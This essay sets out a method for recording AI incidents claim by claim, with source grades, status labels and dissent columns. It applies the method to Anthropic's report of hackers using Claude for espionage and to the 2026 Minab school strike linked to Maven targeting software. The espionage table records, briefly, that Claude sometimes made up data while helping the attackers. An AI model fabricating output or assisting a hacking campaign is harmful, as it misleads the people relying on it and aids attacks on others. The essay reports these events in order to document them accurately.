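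X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025, though people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. They also found that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings. The AIID could not find ten raters from opposing camps for each claim, so it could use the method only for a few very contentious sentences.

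### Does agreement track truth?

A fair procedure can produce unbalanced results. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Posts by Republicans received 60% of all the notes and 70% of the 19,569 notes that raters of differing views found helpful. Raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

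Renault and colleagues checked whether Republicans post more on X and found that Democrats do. They also argue that a surplus of liberal contributors would show up mainly among proposed notes, and that the bridging rule should then filter it out, but the gap grew after filtering. This makes it hard to attribute the gap to biased raters. Selection could still play some part, since contributors choose which posts get a note, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that 71% of notes lean toward their author's own camp. *Request a Note* (2025) weakens this objection because it found that even among posts on which users had asked for a note, Republicans' posts were more likely to receive one.

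The evidence that agreed notes are accurate is good but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. An earlier experiment, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), found that the average ratings of liberals and conservatives on the same articles correlated at 0.82, rising to about 0.9 when raters had looked for evidence or reviewed it. Three or four raters who had done so performed as well as one journalist.

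The absence of agreement is much weaker evidence about a note's accuracy than its presence. Suppose 10% of accurate notes reach helpful status but only 0.5% of inaccurate ones do. A displayed note then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises a reader's confidence that it is accurate from 50% to 95%. An undisplayed note has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.995, about 0.9, which lowers that confidence only from 50% to 47.5%. Mohammadi and colleagues mention a campaign group's finding that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election were never displayed. Scam warnings win agreement easily, according to *Two Fault Lines*, while the subjects that most need a judgment tend not to get one.

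Both camps can also agree on something false, such as a shared myth. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends seeking approval from diverse viewpoints, but concedes that this is "not obviously the right approach" to correcting misinformation. Its main argument is that notes approved this way persuade people. That is a good reason to ask readers from both camps whether a sentence describes a dispute fairly, but a weak reason to let them vote on whether an AI system was running, which can be settled by checking the maintenance log.

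### A specimen record

A record can combine most of these methods if it gives each claim its own row. Five status labels are enough:

- Alleged: an identified source makes the claim, and nobody has conceded it or ruled on it.
- Admitted: the developer or deployer has conceded it.
- Officially found: a court, regulator or inquiry has found it, and the record names the body and its standard of proof.
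- Disputed: someone has given a specific reason for doubting an alleged claim.
- Withdrawn: the source has retracted it or the evidence has collapsed. The row stays visible.

An unlabeled claim is the editor's own assertion, so only claims that readers can check should go unlabeled. The label "disputed" may replace "alleged" but no other label. If a company objects to a court's finding, the dissent column records the objection and the finding keeps its label. A denial without a reason goes in the same column. These rules remove most of the incentive to dispute every claim.

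Anthropic's account of AI-run espionage in November 2025 makes a good specimen, because it was politically contentious and all of it came from one company:

| Claim | Sources by origin | Status | Dissent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hackers used Claude in a spying campaign | One: Anthropic | Admitted | Kevin Beaumont: no technical traces for others to check | Nov. 13, 2025 |
| 2. AI did 80 to 90% of the work | One: Anthropic | Disputed | Dan Tentler: doubts that attackers get results from AI that nobody else can | Nov. 17, 2025 |
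| 3. The hackers worked for the Chinese state | One: Anthropic | Alleged | Chinese officials reject the accusation | Nov. 13, 2025 |
| 4. Claude sometimes made up data | One: Anthropic | Admitted | None found | Nov. 13, 2025 |
| 5. Claude made thousands of requests per second | One: Anthropic | Withdrawn | Anthropic: thousands in all, often several per second | Nov. 14, 2025 |

The second claim is not an admission, because it makes Anthropic's product look good. Yann LeCun's charge that the company wanted to influence regulation has no row, because it concerns Anthropic's motive and gives no reason to doubt a particular claim. An editor could mention the charge in the description and attribute it to him.

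The change log goes below the table. In a 2017 discussion of disputes on the CVE Program's mailing list, one participant suggested a simple formula giving the date, the objector's name, the entry and the reason. With the editor's own actions and their dates invented for the example, the log might read:

> We opened this record on November 13, 2025, saved Anthropic's report and published its hash. On November 14, we changed claim 5 from "alleged" to "withdrawn" because Anthropic corrected its report. We saved the new version and kept the old one. On November 17, we changed claim 2 from "alleged" to "disputed" because Dan Tentler gave a reason for doubting it.

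Every row contains "One: Anthropic", so a reader can see that the dozens of news stories about the campaign added no second origin, and that removing Anthropic would leave every row without a source. A critic who wants to change the record has to name a row and give a reason, and the next reader will find both in the log.

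## A worked example: the Minab school strike

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a planning tool that ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so the strike soon appeared in AI incident databases. The case is hard because the US and Iranian governments were at war, both companies had reputations to protect, and most of what the public knows about the software's role came from anonymous sources.

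### From the first denials to December

Iran blamed the United States and Israel. By March 6 neither country had claimed responsibility, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Pentagon was investigating, according to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). Reuters reported on March 5 that investigators in an initial military inquiry thought US forces were probably responsible, according to a later Reuters article, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

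On March 7 President Trump said Iran had carried out the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The next day a video appeared that seemed to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Trump then suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk, though neither Iran nor Israel has any. Israel denied any part in the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the United States never targets civilians, and accused Iran of firing missiles from schools.

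Two newspapers raised the question of AI on March 11. The New York Times (2026) reported that the inquiry had provisionally found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated target data. Unnamed officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime", a phrase that *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes. The paper reported that investigators had nevertheless examined whether AI models or other software were to blame.

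The Washington Post reported that the school building had been on an American target list, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. One person familiar with the strike said the list described the building as a factory. The Post also reported that Maven had suggested and ranked targets for the campaign. A former senior defense official warned against concluding that Maven had picked the school, because the site had probably been on a list for years.

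Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published a week later, again relied on unnamed sources. Commentators also focused on human responsibility. The blogger Tom (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which Kevin T. Baker argued that the public had wrongly treated the strike as an AI targeting error, and that systems like Maven put lethal human decisions beyond accountability. Crootof (2026) is titled *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

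American officials conceded little after that. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. On June 24 Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Also in June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

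In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to release its findings within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. CNN then reported that investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

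In a report published on September 17, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on a sports hall in the city of Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. According to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity against its own people. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply.

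The wording of the UN finding is easy to distort. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. Anzalone also quotes the mission's own wording, that the US acted "wilfully" with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". That means American forces aimed at the building and were reckless about finding out what it was. A reader who sees only "intentionally" may think they knew it was a school.

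Within days Bloomberg published an account based on people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives its main points:

1. Military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.
2. Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day of the war.
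3. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes.
4. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

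On October 13 Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth when the Pentagon would release its findings. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. On November 24 Iran's ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, accused the United States at the UN Security Council of using Maven and Claude in its strikes, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). As of November 26, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). As of December, the public account of AI's role still depends on leaks.

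### What the AIID and AIM recorded

In August, *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database had two reports, the Post's article and Baker's. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, worded the description carefully, giving a toll of at least 150 and placing Maven in "the campaign's targeting workflow" without claiming that Maven chose the school. The title is weaker because "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System" casts doubt on whether Maven uses AI, which nobody disputes, when the doubt is about what Maven did in this strike.

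The record also includes a machine-generated classification under MIT's scheme, which lists "AI" as the entity that the reports present as the main cause of the risk. But Baker wrote one of the two attached reports to refute that conclusion. A reader who downloads the classifications as a spreadsheet will see "AI" without Baker's objection or Atherton's "reportedly".

AIM has at least four entries that cover the strike, and their machine-written summaries disagree:

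- In the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, Maven's recommendations "contributed" to a mistaken attack that killed over 175 civilians.
- The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* links Maven's strike options to the school bombing and gives no toll.
- In the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*, Claude was "reportedly involved" and about 120 children died.
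- In the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error, which killed 165 to 180 civilians.

A fifth entry, the OECD's *Palantir Deploys AI-Powered Mobile Data Centers in War Zones* (2026), cites the same bombing as a harm. Anyone who counts AIM's entries on AI in the Iran war will count this strike several times.

The "reportedly Claude" entry also contradicts itself. Its summary describes civilian deaths, but AIM labels it a hazard, and the explanation reads "no direct harm or incident has occurred". AIM's vote among articles, described earlier, probably produced this mismatch. The entry groups six Italian articles from March 18 and 19, most of them about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The model classed three as hazards, two as complementary information and one as an incident, so "hazard"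 was the most common label. The entry's explanation matches, word for word, the model's explanation for one of the hazard articles. Only one article, a commentary in TPI, linked Claude to a fatal targeting error, according to the model's notes. The entry seems to have taken the cause in its summary from that commentary and its label from the other articles.

### The record, claim by claim

The record below uses the earlier layout, with one row per claim. "Unnamed officials" means people who spoke to reporters about the Pentagon's inquiry or the choice of targets. They count as one origin because nobody outside those newsrooms can tell whether they are different people.

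| Claim | Sources by origin | Status | Dissent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missiles hit the school | Satellite images; videos; survivors and parents | No label, because readers can check the images | None found | Feb. 28 |
| 2. US forces fired them | Tomahawk video; unnamed officials; UN mission | Officially found by the UN mission, on "reasonable grounds to believe" | Trump: "I don't think it was us" | Sept. 17 |
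| 3. At least 157 people died, 123 of them children | Airwars and the UN mission, possibly one origin; Minab's prosecutor, who counted 156 | Officially found by the UN mission | No US figure | Sept. 17 |
| 4. Outdated target data led to the strike | Unnamed officials, through several news organizations | Alleged | Cooper: the school stood on an active missile base | March 11 |
| 5. The US used Maven in the campaign | Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon; people who spoke to the Post | Admitted | None found | March 12 |
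| 6. Maven recommended this target | One: people involved in the inquiry, through Bloomberg | Alleged | Palantir denies fault, but not the recommendation | September |
| 7. Claude contributed to this strike | One commentary, with no known source inside the military | Disputed | Unnamed officials: Claude does not directly create targets | March 18 |
| 8. AI was the main cause | Machine-written database text; a newsletter headline | Disputed | Unnamed officials: human error | March 18 |

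The Admiralty grades that follow (a letter for the source, a number for the information) apply to the best source for each claim.

**Missiles hit the school (B1).** The Post verified a video of the aftermath. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a visual investigation, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters that included the destroyed school. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., while a surviving teacher remembered 11:16. The UN mission counted two missiles and Iran's education ministry three. An editor can write "at least two missiles" without settling the exact number or the time.

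**The claim that US forces fired them rates B1.** The Tomahawk in the video hits a neighboring building, so the video alone doesn't show what hit the school. But eight munitions experts reviewed it for the Post, and unnamed American officials, speaking against their government's interest, separately confirmed that the military's own inquiry pointed to US forces. Trump offered no evidence for either of his explanations.

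Whether the United States has admitted the strike depends on how one reads the word "correlated". According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, American officials had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base. Shalev writes that Cooper conceded a correlation with an American missile, which is a larger concession. An editor should find the May 19 testimony and quote it before writing "admitted". Airwars also reports that Cooper later denied that American munitions had hit 38 of the 39 Iranian schools and healthcare institutions where The New York Times had documented damage, but left out Minab. He may have left it out because the inquiry was unfinished, so the omission isn't an admission, but he would have had good reason to include Minab if the inquiry had cleared US forces.

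**At least 157 people died: B2.** Apart from the much lower counts of the first day, published figures run from about 120 to 180, but they don't all measure the same thing. The figure of about 120 counts only children. Among the totals, much of the spread comes from the date:

| When | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Feb. 28 | Minab's governor | 51 students |
| March 1 | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
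| March | Iranian state media, in different reports | 168, or at least 175 |
| April 9 | Ebrahim Taheri, Minab's prosecutor | 156, including a six-month-old fetus |
| By October | Airwars | At least 157, all named |

Taheri's figure deserves extra weight because he lowered a toll that his own government had been publicizing. He listed 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and the fetus. Airwars matched most of the names with other sources and at first set its minimum at 152. It later raised the minimum to 157, including 123 children. The UN mission reported the same two numbers. The mission may have counted separately, but unless it shows how, an editor should treat the two counts as coming from one source.

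Older death tolls kept circulating. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state television, still gave 168 in July, three months after the prosecutor had corrected it. In March, Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) had attributed a toll of at least 168 to "UN and Iranian officials". The UN's rights chief was probably repeating the Iranian figure, since he had spoken of "a reported 168", according to The Standard's *UN demands justice after Iran school strike*.

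**The claim that outdated target data led to the strike rates F2.** The letter is F because readers can't judge the reliability of people they can't identify. The information fits the satellite images, which show that the building once belonged to the IRGC compound, that a wall separated it by about 2016, and that it had a play area by 2017. An unnamed official also told the Associated Press (AP) that an analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier but that the information had not spread across the agencies, according to an AP video on Dailymotion. The images show that an old target file would have been wrong, but not that the military used one.

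Human rights groups add less support for this claim than they appear to. The UN mission reported that "credible civil society organizations" considered outdated intelligence part of the most likely explanation. But Human Rights Watch, one of the best-known groups, took the finding from the Times, as its *Iran* (2026) states, so at least part of this agreement goes back to the same unnamed officials. Amnesty International did contribute its own analysis of satellite images, which dated the wall.

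Cooper's statement that the school stood on an active missile base is in the dissent column because it suggests that the file was right about the site. His statement and the satellite images may both be accurate, since a walled-off school can stand beside a working base. The Post's experts said the location did not make the school a legitimate target.

**The claim that the US used Maven in the campaign is graded B1.** Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in the war at a Palantir conference on March 12. He called the system "revolutionary", so his statement also promoted it and gets no extra weight as an admission against interest. The claim doesn't need that weight, because five other people told the Post the same thing. Darzi's accusation in November adds nothing, since American newspapers had reported Maven's use eight months earlier.

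**The claim that Maven recommended this target is graded F3.** Bloomberg's sources were in a position to know, and the claim fits Stanley's account of how Maven works. But it has only one origin. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) attributes its account to the same officials in the Pentagon's inquiry, so Iran's state broadcaster was passing on an American leak. EconoTimes and several newsletters did the same. Klare had written in May that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" and attributed this to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, but did not say how that assessment became public. The assessment probably comes from the same inquiry. The former official's warning doesn't contradict Bloomberg, because people may have listed the building years ago and Maven may then have recommended it from their list.

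**Claude contributed to this strike: F6.** The evidence so far is not enough to judge this claim. The Post reported that Claude was part of the US version of Maven, and the Times that it helps to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude processed the file on this building. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. Amodei's statement that he did not know is plausible for a supplier, but it also suits Anthropic, which was suing the administration at the time. Citing press reports, Anthropic's lawyers told the court that the military had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the company's tools. An editor who added this filing as a new source would be counting those press reports twice.

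**AI was the main cause: F4.** *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg account that lists old intelligence, staff cuts and excessive trust in software. The Pentagon has published no findings, so it has not blamed anything. Officials who told the Times in March that AI was an unlikely cause probably meant a malfunction, while those who spoke to Bloomberg described people who trusted a working system too much. Both accounts could be right, and officials in both groups had colleagues to protect.

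Whether Maven was the "main cause" also depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody has published real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that staff using the older, slower process would have noticed the school and stopped the strike 30% of the time, while staff working at Maven's speed would have done so 5% of the time. The strike would then happen in 70 of 100 cases without Maven and in 95 with it, so 25 of those 95 strikes, or about 26%, would not have happened without Maven. If the slower process would have caught the mistake 80% of the time, the share would be 75 of 95, or 79%. An analyst had once recognized the school, which is some reason to think that a longer check might have worked. But the military also ignored warnings about old data, which suggests that more time might not have helped.

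### Removing each side's sources

The first sensitivity check removes all official statements from the US government, Palantir and Anthropic. It keeps the leaks, because the officials behind them were not speaking for the government. The second check removes Iranian state media, Iranian officials and all anonymous sources.

| Claim | Grade | Without official US and company statements | Without Iranian state media, Iranian officials and anonymous leaks |
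|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit the school | B1 | Stands | Stands |
| US forces fired them | B1 | Stands | Stands |
| At least 157 people died | B2 | Stands | The number falls, but not the claim that many children died |
| Outdated target data led to the strike | F2 | Stands as an allegation | Falls |
| The US used Maven in the campaign | B1 | Stands on the Post's sources | Stands on Stanley's statement |
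| Maven recommended this target | F3 | Stands as an allegation | Falls |
| Claude contributed to this strike | F6 | Falls | Falls |
| AI was the main cause | F4 | Falls | Falls |

Three claims survive both checks in full: missiles hit the school, US forces fired them, and the US used Maven in the campaign. The second is the most politically sensitive. Without Iranian sources or leaks, it is still supported by the Tomahawk video, the UN mission's finding and Cooper's "correlated". The editor should find out who first posted the video, because a critic could exclude it if an Iranian state agency did. The claim would then depend mainly on the UN mission. American critics may want to reject the mission too, but they would also lose its findings about the Iranian government. Iran's defenders would likewise lose those about US forces.

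The toll doesn't depend on American sources, since the United States has published no count of its own, but it is weaker without Iranian ones. Foreign reporters need explicit permission from the Iranian authorities, according to AFP, which could not verify the toll, and many of the families' accounts on Airwars' page come from Iranian news agencies. Time and Foreign Policy published interviews with relatives, and the AP interviewed civilians inside and outside Iran, so the evidence for many of the children's deaths doesn't depend on state media. To find a minimum that a critic of Tehran would accept, an editor could count the names on Airwars' list that have at least one source outside Iran's media.

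The claims about outdated data and Maven's recommendation survive only the first check, and only as allegations. If a critic distrusted all American officials, including the unnamed ones, the leaks would be struck out there too, and neither claim would survive either check. That doesn't make the claims improbable, and outdated data seems to me the best explanation so far, but an editor has to write "unnamed officials said" until somebody publishes a document.

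The claims about Claude and about AI as the main cause fail both checks. Each still appears in at least one database, the first in AIM as "reportedly Claude" and the second in MIT's classification of the AIID record.

The wording would also have had to remain accurate from March to September. If an editor had written on March 11 that unnamed officials thought AI an unlikely cause, the editor could have kept that sentence, with its date, when Bloomberg's account appeared, and added the row about Maven's recommendation below it. If the entry had said that AI was not to blame, the editor would have had to retract it.

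### Documents that would settle the rest

The Pentagon's investigation report is the most important missing document. Investigators interviewed the service members involved and, according to CNN, sent their findings to Central Command in April. Even a full report might not answer every question. A summary that blamed "human error" would give the public another official statement to trust or reject, without showing whether Maven had recommended the building.

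Two kinds of records would provide more answers. According to the Post, every potential target in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database has a number and an agency assigned to keep its file up to date. The file on this building should show who listed it, what they thought it was and when anyone last checked. If Maven kept a log for February 28, it could show whether the system recommended the site, whether Claude processed the file, who approved the strike and how long that person spent reviewing it. Parts of both are surely secret, but the senators asked only for an unclassified version, and dates and yes-or-no answers would be enough for most rows of the incident record.

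The useful document for the death toll is the prosecutor's list of names with the DNA test results. Airwars has already compared the names with other sources, and outside forensic experts could check the tests if Iran let them.
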